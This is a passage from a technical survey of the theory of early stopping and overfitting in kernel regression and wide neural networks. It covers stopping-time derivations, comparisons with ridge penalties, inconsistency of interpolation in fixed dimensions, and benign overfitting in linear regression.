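The third component contains more noise than signal, so learning it completely raises its error from 0.01 to 0.04. The best stopping time for each component alone is $\frac{1}{s}\ln(1 + nc^2/\sigma^2)$, which gives 3.3, 12.5 and 22 here. Training has to stop at the same time for all three, so the best stopping time overall is a compromise. The total error is lowest at about t = 13, where it is 0.077.

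### Deriving the best stopping time

The same trade-off gives the stopping time for a kernel with infinitely many components, such as the NTK on an interval. For simplicity, we assume that its eigenvalues equal $j^{-2}$ and that the target belongs to its RKHS with norm at most R.

By time $t$, kernel regression has mostly learned the components $j$ for which $t/j^2$ is at least 1, which are roughly the first $\sqrt{t}$. Each adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the total variance is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{t}/n$.

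For the bias, the RKHS condition says that $\sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j \le R^2$. The expression $\lambda e^{-2\lambda t}$ is never larger than $1/(2et)$, the value it takes at $\lambda = 1/(2t)$. Therefore

$$\sum_j c_j^2 e^{-2\lambda_j t} = \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}\,\lambda_j e^{-2\lambda_j t} \le \frac{R^2}{2et}.$$

The squared bias falls at least as fast as 1/t while the variance grows like $\sqrt{t}/n$. The two balance when $t^{3/2}$ is proportional to n, so the best stopping time is of order $n^{2/3}$ and the error is of order $n^{-2/3}$. If σ and R are both 1, the stopping time is about $0.5\,n^{2/3}$ and the error is at most about $1.1\,n^{-2/3}$.

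| Training examples | Stopping time | Components learned | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 7 | 0.011 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 14 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 71 | 0.00011 |

This calculation treats the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix as those of the kernel, and it measures error only on the training inputs. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) addressed both limitations in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*. They bounded the error of stopped kernel regression on both training inputs and new ones, and obtained minimax rates for several classes of kernels.

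At the best stopping time, the model has hardly begun to fit the noise. With 1,000 examples, it has learned about seven of a thousand components, and about 98% of the noise variance remains in its training errors. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and one in ten is wrong. The best predictor under squared loss then outputs +0.8 or −0.8, and a model close to it disagrees with nearly every wrong label in its training set. By contrast, the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on corrupted labels reproduced all the wrong ones. Even if those networks stopped before reaching zero loss, they had trained well past the stopping time in this derivation.

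### The theorems for wide networks

Lai and colleagues turned the calculation into a theorem about networks. They assume that each input is a single number, that the target lies in the RKHS of the NTK and that the noise is Gaussian. If a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network stops at a time proportional to $n^{2/3}$, then for large n its excess risk is at most

$$C\,n^{-2/3}\log^2(6/\delta)$$

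with a probability of almost 1 − δ, where C does not depend on n or δ. A known lower bound shows that no method can beat $n^{-2/3}$ over this class of targets, whatever it does with the data. The stopped network therefore achieves the minimax rate. In the same paper, the theorem about networks that nearly interpolate, and predict poorly, concerns times beyond order $n^2 \log n$. With 1,000 examples, $n^{2/3}$ is 100 and $n^2 \log n$ is about 7 million.

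For eigenvalues that decay like $j^{-\beta}$, the same balancing argument gives a stopping time of order $n^{\beta/(\beta+1)}$ and an error of order $n^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}$. *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* covers inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions, where β is d/(d − 1). Stopping at a time proportional to $n^{d/(2d-1)}$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$, which again matches the minimax lower bound. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, list a similar minimax result by Li, Yu and colleagues, which requires the input density to decay fast enough.

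These rates seem to depend little on the dimension d, since the exponent d/(2d − 1) never drops below 1/2. But as d grows, a target must be smoother to belong to the RKHS. *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that an even function on the sphere is certain to belong to it if its first d/2 derivatives are bounded. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, that would be 1,536 derivatives. If one assumes only that the target is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, the minimax rate is $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with less than four times as much for a target in the RKHS. The theorems show that early stopping is as good as any method on targets in the RKHS, but they don't establish whether the target in image recognition is one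 of them.

### Early stopping compared with a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty can also keep kernel regression from fitting noise. It adds λ times the squared norm of the function to the average squared error, which multiplies the component with eigenvalue s by $s/(s+\lambda)$ instead of $1 - e^{-st}$. The two factors are similar when λ = 1/t.

| Eigenvalue | Fraction learned, stopping at t = 10 | Fraction learned, ridge with λ = 0.1 | Penalty equivalent to stopping at t = 10 |
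|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

The last column uses a lemma by Ali and colleagues, which shows that stopping at time $t$ gives exactly the same model as training to the end with a penalty of $s/(e^{st}-1)$ on each component. Ridge penalises all components equally, while early stopping barely penalises the strong ones.

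Ali and colleagues proved that the error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, for every t and any set of training inputs. In a component with eigenvalue s, gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-st}$ of the signal unlearned, which is never more than the $1/(1+st)$ that ridge leaves. It also learns at most 1.2985 times as much of the noise, so the error from noise is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. For predictions on new inputs, they could prove the bound only on average over targets with no preferred direction. On that average, no method has lower error than ridge with the best penalty, and gradient flow stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times that error. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

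Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the two methods without averaging over targets. They proved that the error of gradient descent, stopped at the right time, is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge, while ridge's error can be larger by a power of n even with the best penalty. This can happen when the target is much smoother than the kernel requires, because ridge leaves more of the strong components unlearned. When st = 10, ridge leaves 9% of them unlearned and early stopping leaves 0.005%. With eigenvalues $j^{-2}$ and a sufficiently smooth target, no ridge penalty can guarantee an error below order $n^{-4/5}$, but early stopping can achieve $n^{-8/9}$. The proofs assume that the features are independent after rescaling, but kernel features generally are not.

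For a target that merely belongs to the RKHS, the bounds of Wu and colleagues give both methods the same $n^{-2/3}$ as before. So for the targets in Lai and colleagues' theorem, a suitable penalty would protect against noise as well as early stopping does. A network that trained for a long time with a penalty on large weights may therefore predict well because of the penalty. Either method can also make the other redundant. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) studies gradient flow on a loss that includes a ridge penalty. If the penalty is at least of the order of the noise-to-signal ratio, the prediction error on the training inputs typically falls throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show, for a noisy classification task, that early stopping doesn't help some kernels even without a penalty.

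In practice, networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. Wu and colleagues compared one stochastic pass through the data with ordinary gradient descent stopped at the best time. When the eigenvalues follow a power law, the error of ordinary gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger. But they also constructed a problem with one large eigenvalue and many tiny equal ones. There, ordinary gradient descent has an error of at least order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while one stochastic pass achieves order $(\log n)/n$. Slowly decaying spectra of this kind are also the ones that permit benign overfitting in linear regression, so the optimality of stopped gradient descent is best established where benign overfitting does not occur.

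The results above are for squared loss, but most classifiers are trained with logistic loss or cross-entropy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that early stopping resembles a ridge penalty less closely under logistic loss. At matching points, the two solutions can differ in size by a factor of up to 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. But early stopping can also help more than it does under squared loss. For a broad class of over-parameterised problems, the number of examples that stopped gradient descent needs grows polynomially as the target accuracy tightens, while any interpolating method needs exponentially many.

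### Choosing the stopping time from data

According to the theorems, the stopping time should grow like $n^{2/3}$, but the constant depends on the noise level and the size of the target, which practitioners rarely know. They usually hold back some of the labelled examples as a validation set, track the error on them during training and keep the model with the lowest error. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári expect this to worsen the error bound only by a constant factor, though they do not analyse it.

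Raskutti and colleagues found a rule that needs no held-out data. It computes the balance between bias and variance from the eigenvalues $s_i$ of the kernel matrix divided by n. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) writes the rule out. With noise of variance 1, training stops at the first time t for which

$$\frac{1}{t} < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min\{1,\, t s_i\}.$$

The left side represents the squared bias. The right side represents the variance, because its sum counts the components learned so far, with weak ones counted partially. For eigenvalues $j^{-2}$, the sum is about $2\sqrt{t}$, so the rule stops training at $t = (n/2)^{2/3}$. With 1,000 examples that is 63, close to the 50 in the table above. With high probability, the squared error on the training inputs at the stopping time is at most $12/t$. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the rule compared favourably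 with one based on held-out data.

The rule still needs the noise level and a fixed kernel with computable eigenvalues. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, proposed an alternative based on the minimum discrepancy principle, which stops training once the training error falls to the level expected from noise alone. It assumes only that the target lies in the RKHS, and it achieves minimax rates for several types of kernel. In simulations it performed about as well as cross-validation, which repeats the validation-set method on different splits of the data. For linear models, *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) estimates the stopping time from the training data before training starts.

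The discrepancy principle stops training when the training error matches the noise. This can happen long before the model classifies every training example as labelled, although the two points may be close together if the labels are clean. When many labels are wrong, the model still disagrees with most of them at the earlier point, and training it until it reproduces them all means learning much more noise.

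The best time also depends on the size of the model, in a way that the infinite-width theorems do not capture. Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, studied a linear model with d features that contain more information than the task needs. When d is much larger than n, the best stopping time is roughly

$$\frac{n}{d}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\|\theta^*\|^2$ is the strength of the signal. This has the same form as the best time for a single component, because the non-zero eigenvalues are then all close to d/n. Doubling the number of features halves the time. Shen and colleagues saw the same trend in residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 20% label noise. The wider the network, the earlier its test error reached its minimum. In the NTK limit, by contrast, the best time settles down as the width grows.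 Part of the difference may only be a matter of units, since under the usual way of scaling weights a wider network learns faster at the same learning rate.

### Consistency of early-stopped networks

Consistency is a weaker guarantee than a minimax rate, but it can cover far more targets. A method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as the data grow, however slowly. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks in binary classification, with only the first layer trained, using the logistic loss. The proof assumes nothing about the data except that the inputs are bounded, so the labels can be arbitrarily noisy. With enough examples, neurons and training steps, the stopped network approaches the lowest possible classification error, and its outputs approach the true probabilities of the two classes.

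The proof compares the network with an infinitely wide model whose features come from the NTK, and it requires the weights to stay near their starting values. It uses a width of order $1/\varepsilon^8$ to bring the excess logistic risk down to order ε if one knows in advance how far the weights should move, and $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ if not. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these widths are 100 million and about 20 trillion neurons. Ji and colleagues also point out that with noisy data their training stops before the network would leave the kernel regime and does not reach zero training error. Their theorem therefore shows that a network can predict optimally without fitting the noise, which differs from benign overfitting, where a network predicts well despite fitting the noise.

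Kuzborskij and Szepesvári came closest to avoiding the kernel. For noiseless labels, they divide the input space into small cells, as in analyses of the nearest-neighbour rule, and show that the trained network varies little within each cell. This argument does not use the NTK and yields the minimax rate for Lipschitz targets. The network can train all the way to interpolation because there is no noise to fit. For noisy labels, however, they had to use the NTK and assume that the target lies in its RKHS. Training then stops after at most about $n^{1/3}$ steps.

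Yang and Li dropped the assumptions about the input distribution, except that the inputs lie on a sphere. They proved that an early-stopped two-layer network of large but finite width has an error of the same order as that of early-stopped kernel regression with its NTK. The stopping time is of the order of one over that error, as in the derivation above, where the stopping time is $n^{2/3}$ and the error is $n^{-2/3}$. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's excess risk with noisy labels also goes to zero, though more slowly than Yang and Li's. Yang and Li describe Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound as suboptimal because it contains a term $\sigma^2$ that does not shrink, but the bound is on the full test error, which cannot be lower than $\sigma^2$.

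All these guarantees for networks with noisy labels rely on the NTK or on weights that stay close to their starting values, and none covers a network that learns its features. They also show only that early stopping is sufficient for good prediction. Ji and colleagues state that they have not proved it necessary, and that interpolating networks might predict well too.

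## Why does fitting the noise exactly spoil kernel regression in a fixed number of dimensions?

When kernel regression fits noisy labels exactly, some of the noise remains in its predictions for new inputs, and more data doesn't remove it. Theorists have proved this, or something very close to it, for the kernels that describe wide ReLU networks when the number of input dimensions stays fixed as the data grow. The unfavourable half of the second premise therefore holds in the strict sense that the excess risk does not vanish. But for these kernels the damage is moderate and seems to shrink as the dimension rises.

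### Joining the dots

Lai and colleagues worked out what function a wide two-layer ReLU network learns once it has fitted its data. They took n inputs spaced evenly between 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the labels. If the network is wide enough and trains for longer than a constant times $n^2 \log n$, it nearly matches the function that joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. With high probability, the two differ by at most order $\sqrt{\log n}/n^2$ everywhere on the interval.

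The excess risk of straight-line interpolation is easy to calculate. At a fraction u of the way from one training input to the next, the prediction contains the noise $(1-u)\varepsilon_i + u\,\varepsilon_{i+1}$. Its variance is σ² at the training points and σ²/2 halfway between them, and the average over the gap is

$$\sigma^2\int_0^1 \left[(1-u)^2 + u^2\right]du = \frac{2\sigma^2}{3}.$$

Straight lines also miss the curvature of the target, but that error vanishes as more data shrinks the gaps between training points. The noise term does not depend on n, because each prediction is still a weighted average of only two noisy labels.

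If σ and the norm of the target are both 1, the bound from the previous section puts the error of early stopping at about 0.011 with 1,000 examples and 0.00011 with a million. The fully trained network has an excess risk of 0.67 in both cases, about 60 times the early-stopping error with 1,000 examples and 6,000 times with a million.

The same network does less badly as a classifier. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1, and one in ten is wrong. A line between two neighbours with opposite labels crosses zero halfway between them, so the network classifies new inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Its overfitting is therefore tempered, with a test error of 18% compared with a Bayes risk of 10%.

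### How long the damage takes

The time $n^2 \log n$ comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For evenly spaced inputs, this eigenvalue is of order $1/n$. Gradient flow divides it by $n$, so the network learns the slowest pattern in the labels at a rate of about $1/n^2$. The extra factor of $\log n$ makes the unlearned part of that pattern negligible.

With 1,000 examples, the theorem applies at a time of about 7 million, but much of the damage happens long before then. In the rough calculation of the previous section, the noise in the predictions has variance $\sigma^2\sqrt{t}/n$. At $t = 100$, near the best stopping time, this is 1% of $\sigma^2$. It rises to 10% at $t = 10{,}000$ and about 30% at $t = 100{,}000$. Near $t = n^2$, or a million, the network has learned most of the $n$ patterns and the growth levels off.

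The stopping time therefore doesn't have to be exact. For a target in the RKHS, the excess risk vanishes as long as training time grows with n but more slowly than $n^2$. Stopping at a time proportional to n, for instance, leaves noise of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is worse than the minimax rate but still goes to zero. Training for a fixed multiple of $n^2$ leaves a fixed share of the noise in the predictions, even though the training loss has not reached zero.

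### Where the noise goes

The same thing happens with many kernels besides the one that gives straight lines. In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) studied kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, with the training inputs on a regular grid. They proved that, for any nonzero target, ridgeless regression with these kernels does not converge to the target as n grows.

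We can calculate the effect of fitting the noise for n evenly spaced training inputs on a circle, where the kernel's eigenfunctions are waves and the wave of frequency k has eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The waves with frequencies m, m ± n, m ± 2n and so on take the same values at all n inputs, so the labels determine only the sum of their coefficients. Ridgeless regression picks the combination with the smallest norm, which divides that sum among the waves in proportion to their eigenvalues. If their shares are $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$, which add up to 1, the noise in that sum contributes $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_l p_l^2$ to the excess risk.

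If one wave has nearly all of the share, the sum of squares is close to 1 and almost all of the noise enters the predictions. If a hundred waves have equal shares, the sum of squares is 0.01, because the waves add up to the noise at the training inputs and mostly cancel elsewhere. For eigenvalues proportional to $k^{-2}$, as in the one-dimensional NTK, the sum of squares for frequency m is $1 - \frac{2}{3}\sin^2(\pi m/n)$. Its average over all n frequencies is 2/3, which gives the same excess risk as joining the training points with straight lines.

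Making the kernel narrower spreads the noise more thinly, because a narrow kernel's eigenvalues stay nearly equal up to high frequencies, but it also divides the signal among the waves in the same way. The model then reproduces the signal at the training inputs and loses most of it in between. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that no kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data, avoids both this loss of signal and the damage from fitting the noise.

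### Random inputs and other kernels

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) gave the first proof of this kind in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. It covers the Laplace kernel, $\exp(-c\|x-x'\|)$, where c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. They chose this kernel partly because it had behaved more like a ReLU network than the Gaussian kernel did in earlier experiments. They assume that the inputs are random with a density bounded above and below on a ball, that the target is smooth and not zero everywhere, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under these assumptions, in any fixed odd dimension d, the excess risk stays above a positive constant with high probability, whatever the value of c.

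The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. Neighbouring training inputs in d dimensions are typically about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. If the kernel is at least that wide, the fitted function is fairly smooth at that scale. Because it has fitted the noise, it is off by exactly 1 at every training input, and because it is smooth, it stays wrong throughout a small ball around most of them. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n and there are about n balls, so they cover a fixed share of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the fitted function drops towards zero between the training inputs and misses the target. This case requires assuming that the target isn't zero everywhere, since a narrow kernel would then predict well by accident.

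*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended the result to even dimensions and to a family of kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space. Such a space contains the functions whose derivatives up to some order s are square-integrable (s need not be a whole number). The proof requires s to lie between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so the proof covers it in three or more dimensions.

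The upper limit on s comes from the method of proof, which works only if the norm of the fitted function reflects the typical distance between neighbours. For very smooth kernels, the norm depends mostly on the closest pair of inputs. Among 1,000 random points in three dimensions, neighbours are typically around 0.1 apart, but the closest pair is only about 0.01 apart. If the labels of that pair differ, the function must change very steeply between the two points, and its norm is then a poor measure of how smooth it is elsewhere. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels fail as well.

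A trained network may not find the function of smallest norm exactly. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved that these results also hold for every function that fits the labels exactly and has a Sobolev norm at most γ times the minimum. With high probability, the excess risk of all such functions stays above a constant that does not depend on n. For square-integrable derivatives, the range of s is the same as Buchholz's, but the theorem also covers other ways of measuring the size of derivatives, for which the fitted function is no longer linear in the labels.

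The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows. In three dimensions with s = 2, the lower bound is proportional to $\gamma^{-6}$, so allowing twice the minimum norm makes it 64 times smaller. A function that fits the noise with steep, narrow spikes has a much larger norm, so the bound may not apply to it. According to *Mind the spikes* (2023), benign overfitting in a fixed dimension requires large derivatives. The paper also extends the negative results to models that nearly interpolate, so stopping just short of zero loss would not avoid the problem.

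### The theorem that covers neural tangent kernels

None of the earlier theorems for random inputs applied to the NTK. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, closed most of this gap. Their main assumption is that the kernel's eigenvalues fall like $i^{-\beta}$ for some β > 1. They also need a technical condition on the eigenfunctions, which holds if all of them stay below a common bound and also holds for the NTK on a sphere with uniformly distributed inputs. For any ε > 0, once n is large enough, the expected excess risk of ridgeless regression is then at least

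$$c\,\sigma^2 n^{-\varepsilon}$$

with high probability over the inputs, where c is a positive constant.

The ridgeless solution is hard to analyse directly, so the proof uses ridge regression to bound its excess risk from below. The excess risk is at least the variance caused by the noise. Adding a ridge penalty λ can only reduce that variance, so the variance with a small penalty is a lower bound for the variance with none. For penalties that are not too small, the variance is known to be about $\sigma^2\lambda^{-1/\beta}/n$. Li, Zhang and Lin showed that this estimate remains valid for penalties almost as small as $n^{-\beta}$. At $\lambda = n^{-\beta}$ the expression would equal σ², but the proof stops just short of that point, which multiplies the bound by $n^{-\varepsilon}$.

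This bound does not prove that the excess risk stays away from zero. The required n depends on ε, so an excess risk that shrank like 1/log n would also satisfy the bound. But for ε = 0.01 and a million examples, the factor $n^{-\varepsilon}$ is still 0.87, so any improvement with more data would be far too slow to explain the test accuracy of real networks. Since a sufficiently wide network stays close to its NTK throughout training, the result also holds for two-layer ReLU networks on the sphere that are trained to the end.

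In *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, Yang (2025) removed one of the assumptions, a mild continuity condition on the kernel, and measured the error in norms that also include roughness. In these norms, under the same condition on the eigenfunctions, the error of ridgeless regression grows without limit. The straight-line example shows how this can happen. The slope between two neighbouring points includes the difference between their noise terms divided by the gap between the points, 1/(n − 1), so with σ = 1 and 1,000 points, a typical slope is about 1,400. With ten times as many points, the slopes would be ten times steeper, but the average squared error would still be 2/3.

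### How the spectrum determines the damage

A lower bound shows that overfitting is not benign, but it doesn't distinguish a tempered method from a catastrophic one. Mallinar and colleagues made that distinction using an approximate formula for the test error of kernel regression, which other researchers had derived with methods from statistical physics. For ridgeless regression, the formula gives each component of the kernel a score between 0 and 1,

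$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa},$$

which measures how fully the model learns that component. The constant κ makes the scores add up to n. As n grows, the error from the target itself becomes negligible, and the test error approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}.$$

If the model fully learned exactly n components, the sum of squares would be n, the denominator would be zero and the test error would be infinite. If it instead learned one tenth of each of 10n components, the sum would be 0.1n and the test error would be only 1.11σ². Slow decay of the eigenvalues spreads the learning over many components, which limits how much the noise raises the test error, much as spreading the noise over many waves did on the circle.

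For eigenvalues $i^{-a}$ with a > 1, replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives $\sum_i L_i^2 = (1 - 1/a)\,n$, so the limiting test error is $a\sigma^2$ and the excess risk is $(a-1)\sigma^2$. Mallinar and colleagues proved that the formula gives benign overfitting for one kind of slower decay and catastrophic overfitting for decay at least as fast as $i^{-\log i}$.

| Kernel without a penalty, inputs in d dimensions | Eigenvalue decay | Limiting excess risk by the formula | Class |
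|---|---|---|---|
| No well-known kernel | $i^{-1}(\log i)^{-a}$, with a > 1 | 0 | Benign |
| Laplace kernel, ReLU NTK | $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ | $\sigma^2/d$ | Tempered |
| Gaussian kernel | $\exp(-i^{2/d})$ | ∞ | Catastrophic |

Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on the network's activation function as well as its width. Mallinar and colleagues note that almost any kernel on a sphere, including the Gaussian one, is the NTK of a wide network with some activation function. An infinitely wide network with an unsuitable activation could therefore overfit catastrophically, while overfitting in a ReLU network is tempered. A fixed ridge penalty makes any of these kernels benign for targets in that kernel's RKHS, and they expect early stopping to do the same for wide networks.

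*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a more general criterion based on the effective rank $r_k$, the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th divided by the largest eigenvalue in that sum. Under this criterion, overfitting is catastrophic exactly when $k/r_k$ grows without limit, and in some settings it is benign when the ratio goes to zero. For eigenvalues $i^{-a}$, the ratio tends to a − 1, which is also the excess risk in units of σ².

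### Testing the formula

Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions by fitting pure noise. They drew inputs from a sphere and gave them random labels with mean zero, so the best prediction was zero everywhere. As the training set grew, the error went towards zero for a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty, levelled off for a Laplace kernel without a penalty, and grew very large for a Gaussian kernel without a penalty. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel without a penalty needed more data before its error began to rise. In a separate test with artificial kernels whose eigenvalues followed an exact power law, the test error at 1,024 examples was close to $a\sigma^2$.

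Those artificial kernels satisfied the formula's main assumption, that the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input behave like independent Gaussian variables. Real kernels do not satisfy it. For example, the eigenfunctions of the kernel $\min(x, x')$ from the second section are sine waves, and the value of the first wave at an input determines the values of all the others.

For that kernel, the formula predicts the right class but overstates the excess risk by half. The kernel's eigenvalues fall like $j^{-2}$, so the formula predicts an excess risk of σ². But ridgeless regression with this kernel joins the training points by straight lines, however the inputs are spaced, and the true excess risk is 2σ²/3.

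For the Gaussian kernel with evenly spaced points on a circle, the formula predicts even the class of overfitting incorrectly. It gives an infinite excess risk from noise, but the shares in the earlier calculation add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1 and the excess risk from noise can never exceed σ². The catastrophic behaviour in the experiments therefore depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the spectrum. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved the tempered and catastrophic cases for features with light tails. They also found that independence between the features matters for guaranteeing tempered overfitting, and they questioned the use of the Gaussian assumption for real kernels.

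### The effect of dimension

The formula's most important result for the early-stopping explanation is the excess risk of σ²/d for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. The exact constant is doubtful, but experiments with the Laplace kernel also show the limiting excess risk falling roughly as 1/d. So in ten dimensions, a wide ReLU network that has fitted all its noise should have an excess risk of only about a tenth of the noise variance.

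Such a small excess risk does little harm to a classifier. If labels are again +1 or −1 and one in ten is wrong, the best predictor outputs +0.8 or −0.8, the noise variance is 0.36, and the formula gives an excess risk of 0.036 in ten dimensions. The model can classify an input differently from the best predictor only if their outputs differ by at least 0.8, which adds at least 0.64 to the expected squared error on that input. This can happen on at most 0.036/0.64, or 5.6%, of new inputs. On those inputs the chance of an error rises from 10% to 90%, so the overall test error is at most 14.5%, and it could be much closer to 10%.

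Such a classifier would reach respectable accuracy without early stopping, although stopping early would still improve its squared error.

The calculation assumes far more data than dimensions, so it may not apply to image datasets such as CIFAR-10. The theorems in this section also assume that the dimension stays fixed as n goes to infinity, so they don't cover the case where both grow together.

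## When can a model fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well?

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if the part of it that fits the noise barely changes its predictions on new inputs. Theorists have proved that this happens in linear regression with many weak features, in kernel regression on some high-dimensional data, and in certain neural networks. None of these results requires early stopping, so it is not the only possible explanation of benign overfitting. But the proofs rely on conditions that ordinary networks may not meet, such as far more input dimensions than training examples, or an activation function with small oscillations.

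### A predicting part and a noise-fitting part

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe such a model as a sum, $f = f_0 + \Delta$. Here $f_0$ is a smooth function that predicts well but does not fit the labels exactly, and $\Delta$ equals the leftover error $y_i - f_0(x_i)$ at each training input and is close to zero almost everywhere else. The sum therefore fits every label exactly, while its predictions on new inputs are almost the same as those of $f_0$.

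Adding narrow spikes in this way can turn a good predictor into an interpolating one. It is harder to show that an ordinary training procedure finds such a function without being designed to. Kernel regression in a fixed number of dimensions did not find one in the previous section, because the functions it produced were too smooth to return to the target between training points. Returning to the target is easier in high dimensions, where the training points are further apart and the spikes can be wider. Among $n = 1{,}000$ random points in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is of order $n^{-1/d}$, which is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.5 in ten and 0.93 in a hundred.

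### Linear regression with many weak directions

In linear regression, training can produce this split by itself. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and each input has 10 strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001, all independent. The target depends only on the strong features. There are many more weights than examples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

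The inner product of an example's weak features with themselves is about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. For two different examples, the 100,000 products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the inner product has a typical size of 0.03. The matrix of these inner products is therefore close to 10 times the identity matrix.

Adding a ridge penalty with coefficient 10 to the sum of squared errors would contribute the same matrix. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore fits the strong features almost as ridge regression would, and recovers 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of their signal. Label noise also adds variance of about $\sigma^2/1{,}000$ along each strong direction, so the ten together add about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the excess risk.

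The weak features fit the remainder, which is nearly all of the noise. At a training input, they reproduce that example's noise in full. At a new input, each training example's noise enters the prediction with a random sign and a typical weight of 0.03/10, or about 0.003. The sum of these contributions has a variance of about $1{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times \sigma^2$, which is another $0.01\sigma^2$. The model therefore fits every noisy label, and noise adds only about $0.02\sigma^2$ to its excess risk.

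Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The theorem uses two effective ranks, the $r_k$ of the previous section and a second one, $R_k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

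Both measure how many directions of similar strength remain after the first k. If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest k for which $r_k \ge bn$, where b is a constant. If $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an excess risk of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. Otherwise, the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. In the example, $k^*$ is 10 and both $r_{10}$ and $R_{10}$ are 100,000, so the formula gives 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02. The first term is the noise in the strong directions, and the second is the noise that leaks out of the weak ones.

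The noise that weak features add at new inputs depends strongly on how many there are. With $p$ Gaussian weak features, it is about $n\sigma^2/(p - n - 1)$. The table holds their total variance at 10 and omits the small contribution of the strong features.

| Weak directions, with 1,000 examples | Noise they add at new inputs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1.00\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | $0.11\sigma^2$ |
| 100,000 | $0.010\sigma^2$ |
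| 1,000,000 | $0.001\sigma^2$ |

The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough. If each of the 100,000 weak directions had variance 0.1, the built-in penalty would be 10,000 instead of 10, and the model would learn only 9% of the signal. The theorem excludes this case by requiring $r_0$ to be small compared with n. $r_0$ is 20 in the original example and about 10,000 in this one.

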